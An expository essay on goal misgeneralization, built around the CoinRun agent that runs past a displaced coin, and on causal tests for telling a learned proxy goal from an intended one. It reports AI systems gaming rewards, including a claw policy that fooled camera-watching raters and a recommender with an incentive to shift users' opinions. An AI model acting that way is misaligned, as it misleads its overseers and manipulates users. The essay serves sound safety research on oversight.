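# Telling a learned proxy goal apart from the intended goal through causal analysis

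## The coin at the end of the level, and the causal terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Designers choose the reward to represent an outcome they want, the intended goal. During training, however, an agent can earn full reward while pursuing a proxy goal, a different outcome that happens to occur alongside the intended one. As long as the two outcomes occur together, the agent's success is consistent with either goal. To find out which goal the agent is pursuing, an overseer has to ask what the agent's behaviour causally depends on.

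The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game where a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and there was no other reward. In every training level the coin stood at the far right end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode (one play-through of a level). Training ran for 200 million time steps over 100,000 computer-generated levels, enough variety that memorising button presses would not have worked, and the agent became good at the game. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still getting past obstacles as skilfully as before. Agents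 trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

The CoinRun experiment is small and, by the standards of the field, old, but later work shows that the agent's run to the wrong place was not a fluke. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch a coloured shape from a maze, most of them one object first and then another. They then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. They gave every object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects that agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents ranked objects consistently even though they had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so nothing had rewarded them for doing so.

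### Skill, reward and goal

Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen and outputs a move. The reward shaped this network during training, but the trained network chooses its moves from the screen alone. Another way to get a policy is imitation learning, which uses the recorded observations and actions of a demonstrator, such as a human driver, to train the policy to produce the action the demonstrator took. This can go wrong similarly, for instance if the policy learns to brake whenever a dashboard light shows that the driver is braking.

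Researchers call the CoinRun result goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a single agent to show how this differs from incompetence. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. In training, it learns to follow an expert bot that knows the order. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored worse than an agent that stands still or wanders about, which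 usually ends such an episode with a reward of 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a formula. Take a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and compute its probability on two suppositions. On the supposition that the run comes from something pursuing a goal, average over all the candidate reward functions R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the weight that R gets in advance. On the supposition that it comes from a mere "device", a fixed rule from observation to action with no goal behind it, average over devices in the same way to get p_dev(τ). A policy then misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its runs there. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares, runs that headed straight for the place where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. Runs that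 blundered about at random from unfamiliar starting points got 0.0674. Langosco and colleagues scripted these runs for the purpose, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the verdict rests on watching what the agent does.

As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, the formula leaves "low reward" undefined. It also covers an agent that could not have achieved the intended goal in the new situation anyway, which sounds more like incompetence. Shah and colleagues therefore also require the model to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. They provisionally count a model as having a capability if a little tuning would bring it out much faster than training from scratch would. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise includes robust capability in the new situations in its definition.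 The CoinRun agent very probably meets this requirement, since reaching a coin halfway along a level takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end.

A misspecified reward is a separate fault, though the results can look similar. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward misspecified to the extent that it departs from its designer's actual preferences. They describe a policy trained to grasp a ball with a claw, using rewards from humans who watched through a camera. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. That policy scored high on a faulty reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scored low in the new levels on a reward that was correct in every level.

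More skill does not fix the problem either. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes bring reward. Improving the world model should make the policy more competent, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the policy may reach the wrong outcome more efficiently.

### The level as a causal graph

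A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to their effects. In CoinRun, the program that lays out a level determines where the level ends and, in training, where the coin goes. The graph therefore has arrows from the layout to the position of the end and the position of the coin. Arrows also run from both positions to the agent's observation, because the screen shows both, and from the observation to the action.

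In training, the coin's position and the end's position are perfectly correlated. Neither causes the other, since dragging the coin to the left would not shorten the level. They are correlated because the level's layout determines both. *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* (Ikram, 2019) uses the epidemiological term "confounder" for a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, meaning the supposed cause and its supposed effect. The layout can also confound the relationship between the coin and the agent's actions. If a policy responds only to the end of the level, the layout determines where the coin is and, through the end's position, influences where the agent goes. The agent's destination then matches the coin's position in every training level, even though the coin has no effect on the agent's actions.

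An intervention breaks such a tie by setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally cause it, and letting everything else run as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this do(x). In *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes, and do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and keeps the rest of the model. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the change to the graph, where the arrow into X disappears along with the confounder's influence on X. P(action | coin = c), the probability of an action given that the coin is at c, may therefore differ from P(action | do(coin = c)), the probability once somebody has put the coin there.

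Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, which replaces the old placement rule with a new one, whereas do(x) would set the position to a constant. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls such a replacement a soft intervention. The coin's position still depends partly on the layout, because the character has to be able to reach the coin. This doesn't matter as long as the coin is away from the end of the level.

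*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives a numerical example from a simpler, T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor was either grass or sand. One agent had trained only in mazes where the floor type matched the side of the pill, and another in all four combinations of floor and side. The two were indistinguishable in matched mazes, where each went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters moved the pill to the left themselves, the agent with the varied training still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536.

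The arithmetic behind that fall shows what the intervention does. Write T for the arm the agent takes, R for the side of the pill and F for the floor. The observed figure is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_F P(T = left | F, R = left) P(F | R = left),

and the figure under intervention is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_F P(T = left | F, R = left) P(F).

Only the last factor changes. In the observational data, a pill on the left always appears with the same floor, so an agent that follows the floor appears to follow the pill. When the experimenters set the pill's position, each floor is weighted by how often it occurs overall, about half the time, and the same agent goes left about half the time. When they set the floor instead, they could control this agent's turn almost completely (0.996 for one floor type, 0.987 for the other), while the figures for the agent with varied training stayed close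 to one half.

A distinguishing case is a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely by treating each goal as a reward function. A level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. The definition runs in only one direction because what matters in training is whether the agent ever loses reward by pursuing the proxy. In CoinRun's training levels, it never did. Even a level with a displaced coin may fail to distinguish the goals if the coin lies on the only route to the end, so that the agent runs into it on the way.

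### Cue, means or goal

Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable, in some circumstances, changes the decision. One of the agents in the T-maze responds to the floor in this sense. It is more plausible that the agent uses the floor to work out which way to turn than that it wants grass, but the definition of responding does not distinguish between the two.

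Suppose, contrary to what happened, that the CoinRun agent had changed its path whenever somebody moved the coin. The coin might have been its goal. It might instead have been a cue, if the agent was trying to reach the end of the level and used the coin to locate it, since the coin had always been there. Or it might have been a means, if the agent had learned to finish episodes quickly, since touching the coin ends the episode. Moving the coin alone cannot distinguish these explanations. An overseer would have to change something else as well, for example by letting the episode continue after the agent touches the coin, and see whether the agent still goes for the coin.

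Everitt and colleagues formalise these roles by adding two kinds of node to a causal graph, one for the agent's decision and one for utility, the quantity the agent maximises. Their running example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks.

| Role | Formal counterpart | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Value of information: knowing the variable before deciding would raise the utility the agent can expect | What the user already thinks |
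| Means | Instrumental control incentive: the decision can affect utility by way of the variable | What the user thinks after reading the posts |
| Goal | The utility node itself | Clicks |

The middle row worries the designers because a system that can gain clicks by changing people's opinions has an incentive to change them. A variable can be a means only if the graph has a path of arrows from the decision through that variable to utility. These definitions assume a known utility and an optimal policy. A trained agent's policy may be far from optimal, however, and its overseer doesn't know what its utility is, or whether it has one. The overseer can still use the definitions to work out which role a variable would play under each candidate goal, and so what to test.

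The roles can also shift during training, so that a means comes to look like a goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collects keys to open chests. Each chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward.

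Déletang and colleagues tested a similar pair of agents by intervention. A reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and a key in the room opened it. Both agents got the reward nearly every time (0.977 and 0.991), so their success rates didn't show what role the key played. When the experimenters closed the door, both agents took the key with probability 0.998. When the experimenters opened it, the agent trained with both open and closed doors took the key with probability 0.513, and the agent trained only with closed doors took it with probability 0.996. The first agent's drop suggests that it treated the key at least partly as a means to the reward. The second agent's behavior is harder to interpret. It may value keys, or it may have learned a routine of taking the key before the reward, and the door experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

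### The overseer's position

Someone evaluating a trained agent can test causes more easily than most people who study them. A doctor cannot observe how the same case of an illness would progress both with a drug and without it. A trained policy is a function, so anyone who can run it can give it two inputs that differ in one respect and compare the outputs. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues used fixes the random seed to make runs repeatable, and lets the experimenter rewind a run, change one thing and see how it then proceeds. None of their tests required looking inside the network. In principle, an overseer with such a simulator can test whether the policy depends on anything in its input without worrying about confounders, because the overseer sets the input directly.

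The hard part is knowing which variables to set. The network's real inputs are pixels, and "the position of the coin" is a human summary of them. Some summaries are hard to vary separately. In CoinRun, for example, the end of the level and the wall at the end are nearly the same thing until somebody rebuilds the game. Déletang and colleagues could immediately see that the floor was the confounder in their T-maze, but they do not expect confounders to be so obvious in general. They regard finding the right hypotheses and experiments as the main challenge of their method, because it takes ingenuity and a lot of work.

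The changes must also be realistic enough to interpret. An experimenter can make a tile of lava appear beside an agent, which might never happen if the system ran by itself. If the agent then behaves strangely, the cause may be the lava or just the unfamiliarity of the picture. This doubt mostly doesn't apply to the CoinRun result, because the agent behaved exactly as before.

Ruling out one goal always leaves other candidates. Moving the coin shows that the agent was not pursuing it, but not what the agent was pursuing instead. Langosco and colleagues name two possibilities, running to the right and heading for a tall wall that faces left, and they needed a further experiment to favour the first. Results from one set of agents are a poor guide to which proxy the next will learn. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between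 a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to favour shape over colour.

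## What it means for an agent to pursue one variable and not another

The CoinRun agent reliably finishes at the right-hand end of the level, but an agent can reach a place reliably without pursuing it. Similarly, a rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop it. The rock example comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), one of several attempts to define in causal terms what the rock lacks. These definitions call for different experiments, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether the agent is pursuing the coin.

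### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that prices its product to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By the same test, a system's policy is aimed at a particular variable if the system would change the policy when its actions affected that variable differently.

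Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice became so slippery that p fell to 0.25, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew about the change would choose left to slip right. It would also switch if somebody started putting the cheese mostly on the left.

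The mouse's choice thus depends both on how its choice affects its position and on how its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Only the cheese is a goal, though, and Kenton and colleagues have a way to show this. If an experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it stands, changes to the ice should no longer affect its choice, because position mattered only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in the graph, so there is no later link to cut, and changes to how the mouse gets the cheese still affect its choice. To confirm that the mouse responds to these changes for the sake of consequences, it must also stop responding when its choice has no effects at all.

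Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such interventions can show which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals. Among other things, the proof assumes that the experimenter can change how every variable depends on its causes. It also assumes that the agent knows about each change, responds optimally, and never switches between equally good policies without a reason.

The test can reveal influence that an ordinary causal graph doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues considered a second version of their recommender, which earns utility from the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than from actual clicks. The model describes the user's original opinions, so no path runs from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to utility, and they judged the design safe for that reason. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers commonly fit such models to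 data on past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would be different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy. The system would therefore be adapting to how it changes people's opinions.

The test is hard to apply in CoinRun because the network stopped learning when training ended. If somebody rewired the game so that the button for running right moved the character left, the network would presumably keep pressing it. Kenton and colleagues accept that a trained policy is generally not an agent by their definition, and they compare it to a thermostat. If somebody swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room. But designers who had known about the swap would have built a different thermostat, and training in a changed game would have produced a different policy. The definition therefore fits the training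 process and the policy together.

Taken together, the training process and the policy are aimed at the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it, so the training process does adapt to changes in what leads to the coin. Strictly speaking, the system's goal is the reward that the coin brings, but if a graph leaves out the real utility, the variables that directly cause it take over its role. The policy from the original training, however, ran past the coin. An overseer who applied this test to the whole system would learn only what the training rewarded, which was never in doubt, and would find no goal by applying it to the policy alone.

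### Granting the outcome in advance

Another approach is to ask what the agent would do if it were going to get the outcome anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still have lit the fire if the car had been doomed already, but not if the money had been on its way. He therefore intends to get the money and does not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that the fire would do both. (These are the agent's own intentions. The "intended goal" is still the one the designers have in mind.)

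To make this exact, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ some alternative, U the agent's utility, and Y_π the values that a set of variables Y would take under π. The agent intends to bring about those values if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, do(Y = Y_π)].

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if Y were the same as under π. If the alternative would then be at least as good, Y was the agent's reason for preferring π. The set Y must also contain nothing unnecessary. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. All three outcomes belong in Y. She will also receive the charity's newsletter, but it is left out of Y because the other three outcomes already account for her choice.

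An overseer usually doesn't know the agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition based on behaviour. The overseer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this test agrees with the definition above if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and adopts a policy only when that policy does strictly better than the alternative.

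Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun. The original agent still runs to the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when a coin is in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that a full test would have to check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible. The experiment rules out the coin as a sufficient reason, by itself, for running to the end.

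The agent also still has to pick up a coin that is within reach, so the coin is not quite guaranteed. If it were, it would count as collected whatever the agent did, and nothing on the screen could convey that to the network. The experiment is therefore closer to an ordinary distinguishing case.

Ward and colleagues do not test whether reaching the end of the level is the agent's reason for running right, but an experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes close. They made the wall at the end permeable so that the character could run past it. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Reaching the wall was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour either, and the remaining explanation is that its goal was to run right for as long as possible.

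That last candidate is hard to accept in advance. An experimenter could start the character in the far right corner and see whether the agent still presses the button for running right. If it does, that might be because pressing the button carries no penalty. An agent that has already reached its goal may keep doing so out of indifference, which is why the proof needs its assumption about strictly better policies.

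The wall experiment also showed a difference between two parts of the trained system. The actor network chooses actions, and it learns with the help of a critic network, which estimates future reward. Kenton and colleagues analyse such a pair as two agents: the actor aims for high estimates from the critic, and the critic aims to be accurate. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, with no discernible difference between when a coin was there and when it wasn't. The trained actor ran straight past that spot, so it wasn't pursuing high estimates from the critic, which this analysis treats as its goal in training.

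Another weakness of the intention test is that it counts means as well as goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to work the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if somebody had already done it. An agent that intends to get the coin may therefore want it only as a means to something else, and checking whether it does requires something like Kenton and colleagues' cut.

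The other weakness is that the overseer and the agent may understand the situation differently. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have made clear to the model what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In CoinRun, an agent that wanted coins but recognised them only next to a wall would run past a coin in the open, and an overseer would wrongly conclude that it didn't care about coins.

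### Agents and devices

Both of these tests require the overseer to intervene, but *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses only observed behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its goals. Physics is the easiest way to predict a falling stone, and supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas saying that it wants to win takes only a few words. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat the room when it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

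In the formal version, an agent is a goal together with a policy that usually takes the best action for that goal, and a device is a rule without a goal. The two explanations start out equally probable. After a run τ, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)),

where p_agt and p_dev are the two averages from Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. The averaging penalises explanations that could have fitted almost anything. In Orseau and colleagues' own grid, a device responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules, each with a tiny share of the probability. There are only four candidate goals, so a run that heads efficiently for one of them favours the agent explanation.

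Langosco and colleagues used a larger set of candidate goals, made up of every open square of the grid and "wherever the goal is now". They started every scripted run at a random square.

| Scripted run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: goes to the goal at its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: goes to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
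| Capability failure: wanders at random unless it comes across the old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means that the run is less surprising under that explanation. For the wandering run, the device explanation is about 14 times as probable as the agent explanation. In the other rows, the agent explanation is much more probable.

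The last column is the same for the policy that pursues the wrong goal as for the robust one, so an overseer cannot use it to tell which goal a policy has. The overseer has to compare the candidate goals instead, weighting each goal R in proportion to p(τ | R) η(R). In training, "go to the usual square" and "go to the goal" fit every run equally well. Once the goal has moved, only "go to the usual square" fits a policy that keeps going there.

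Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that it cannot work when there is very little behaviour to explain. A single choice between two options already has a very short description, and attributing a goal to the system cannot make it much shorter.

CoinRun raises a related worry, because the trained policy may be rather like a thermostat. "Run right and jump over obstacles" is about as simple as "get to the right-hand end", so whether the policy counts as an agent could depend on which devices the observer considered likely to begin with. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence, describing the probability as subjective and their definition of agency as relative.

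### Scoring each candidate goal

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, gives each candidate goal a score instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. Its inventors, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take from Dennett the idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

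MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here D stands for each decision, Pa_D for what the agent observes when making it, and |D| for the number of options. For every level of success at U, from the worst possible to the best, the set Π_U contains the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Each policy serves as a forecast of the agent's behaviour. The formula takes the accuracy of the best forecast and subtracts the accuracy of guessing at random.

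For a single decision d in a situation s, the forecasts have a simple form:

π′(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]).

The number β measures how reliably the forecast agent pursues U. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random. When β is high, it nearly always takes the best option, and when β is negative, it tends to take the worst.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with another mouse, which sees cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best forecast gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for random guessing is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for getting cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would allow a perfect forecast, with an average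 of 0, and would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The same arithmetic works for a simplified CoinRun in which the agent sees where the coin is, chooses left or right once, and always goes right. If the coin is always on the right, "pursues the coin" and "goes right" both predict every choice, and both score 0.69. If the coin is on the left half the time, "goes right" still scores 0.69. A forecast that the agent goes towards the coin with probability a now has an average log probability of ½ ln a + ½ ln(1 − a), which is highest at a = ½. The coin therefore scores 0, because the best forecast based on it is no better than random guessing.

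Other proportions follow in the same way:

| Share of levels with the coin on the left | Score for going right | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The policy is the same in every row, so the coin's score changes only because the levels do. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in one set of situations, and that a goal can score well there merely because it is correlated with the real one. They suggest that scoring policies under interventions might distinguish the two goals, but leave this to future work. Comparing the first row with the fourth is a small example of this approach.

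The last row looks wrong because the coin gets the maximum score even though it is always on the left and the agent, which always goes right, never gets it. MEG rates reliably avoiding something as just as goal-directed as reliably pursuing it, because both are unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative whenever the policy does worse at U than random choice. The coin would then score −0.69.

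The overseer also has to supply the variables, and a poor choice can make the score meaningless. Any policy without randomness can get the maximum score for its own actions. In the stripped-down game, going right is itself the action, so a score of 0.69 shows little more than that the agent always does the same thing. In the real CoinRun, reaching the end takes different moves in different levels, so a high score would be stronger evidence of a goal. If the overseer leaves out the variable that the agent is pursuing, the agent's score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

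Picking the goal with the highest score can also mislead. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a windy grid while avoiding a cliff, and they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell as the target grew, because more policies could then do well by accident. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that maximized it. The optimal policy headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did. An overseer who trusted the highest score would have concluded that the agent had this narrower goal, even though its policy was optimal for the true reward.

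MEG also doesn't separate means from goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are related to a variable T only through a variable S, then S scores at least as high as T. If touching the coin were the only way to end an episode, an agent that cared only about ending episodes would score at least as high for touching the coin as for ending the episode. Kenton and colleagues' method can distinguish means from goals in theory, but MacDermott and colleagues criticise it because its results depend on how someone draws the causal graph. The method identifies the same mouse as an agent if the graph includes separate nodes for how the variables work, but not if the graph leaves them out.

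MEG needs no such nodes, and MacDermott and colleagues give working algorithms for computing it in small environments. But these algorithms require running different policies in the environment, and the computation may well become intractable in large environments. The scores for the stripped-down game are easy to calculate only because the agent makes a single choice.

### Are goals real or ascribed?

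Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that anyone who follows Dennett has given up on measuring goals objectively. If attributing a goal is justified because it makes behaviour predictable, several different attributions may be equally justified. A goal-directedness score then measures how well a system fits somebody's model of it, not a property of the system itself. In their view, researchers who follow Dennett but still speak of detecting an agent's goals are again assuming that there is a definite goal to find.

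Much of their argument is about how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not want cheese that it could only eat later. Any description of a goal can be made more detailed, and there may be no general way to decide which version the mouse has. Similarly, an agent that collects coins wherever they are might be after coins, or after anything round and yellow.

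Some of their other examples are weaker objections. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that, without further qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot affect. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any such goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behaviours then tie for the highest possible score. That is true, but a tie at zero just means that watching the mouse provides no evidence either way. In another example, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Every policy does equally well there too, so the formula again gives zero.

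They also argue that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another, as two mice might when racing for the same cheese. This is a serious limitation for AI systems that deal with people or other AI systems. It matters less in CoinRun, where only one agent is learning.

A defender of Dennett's approach can concede that goals are relative to a list of candidates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the objection this way, arguing that MEG makes the interpretation explicit. Once someone has chosen the candidates, variables and situations, the score depends only on the policy. In the simplified game where the coin is on the left 50% of the time, an observer can't raise the coin's score above 0 by preferring to interpret the coin as the goal.

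The overseer is also asking where the agent will go when the coin and the end of the level are in different places. An attribution that predicts this correctly is useful even if nothing in the network deserves to be called a goal. The difference between wanting coins and wanting round yellow things matters to the overseer only if it could change what the agent does, in which case some situation would distinguish them. This defence is strongest when the overseer can create that situation. Two attributions may both fit everything the agent has done so far but imply different predictions about what it will do next, so their past success does not show which to trust.

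Rajcic and Søgaard would still accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They themselves propose watching how agents behave over time in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment only weakly supports this broad claim, because the small networks sorted data points and had no environment to act in, and the classifiers were given only raw weights,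 not what the networks computed from an input.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a more optimistic view of examining a model's internals. According to the paper, experiments on behaviour could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent would have to maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, nothing relevant could be hidden from view, and the observer would have to be able to design those environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the study looks for information about goals in the models' internal representations as well as in their behaviour.

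## What training and observed behaviour leave undetermined

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn about a perfectly rational agent's goal by designing environments at will and watching the agent act in each. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. In any single environment, many reward functions fit equally well. Some are the same goal in different units, which does no harm, but others are different goals that make the same behaviour optimal in that environment.

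### Different units and different goals

If four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to an agent, it would behave exactly the same if they were worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 instead. Amin and Singh prove that behaviour doesn't change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or the same constant is added to every state. For the constant to have no effect, the agent must receive it whatever it does. If CoinRun paid a point for every step until the level ended, an agent would have a reason to stay away from the coin, because touching it ends the level.

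No experiment can rule out that the agent is completely indifferent either, because an agent that valued every state equally might do anything, including whatever the observer has seen it do. Amin and Singh set this case aside.

CoinRun's problem is that different goals fit the same behaviour. Say the agent values the coin at a and the end of the level at b. In the training levels it gets both at the same spot, so it runs right whether (a, b) is (10, 0), (0, 10) or (5, 5). An observer could build a level with the coin down one branch and the end down another, where reaching either finishes the episode. If both are equally far away and the agent heads for the end, b is at least as large as a. Varying the distances reveals more. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ, the agent should prefer the end whenever

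bγ^m > aγ^k,

where m and k are the numbers of steps to the end and to the coin. Each well-chosen pair of distances narrows the range of possible values for b/a.

Amin and Singh prove a general version of this. An observer who can freely choose how actions move the agent between a fixed set of states can recover the reward function, apart from the choice of units, with only a logarithmic number of experiments. If the observer has to choose from a limited set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

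This guarantee depends on the agent acting optimally in every environment the observer designs. A trained network may make mistakes in an unfamiliar environment, and its choices there are then poor evidence of which goal it learned.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They had human beings in mind, but the argument applies to any policy. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The policy π is the result:

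p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π and has to guess both parts. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner would produce π from it. The agent that runs past the coin could be any of these:

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| Reaching the end of the level | Competent |
| Staying away from the end | Always picks the worst action for its goal |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine whatever the rewards are |
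| Making exactly the moves it makes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Getting the coin | Competent, but convinced that the coin is always at the end |

Every row describes the same policy, so watching the agent in more levels doesn't help distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

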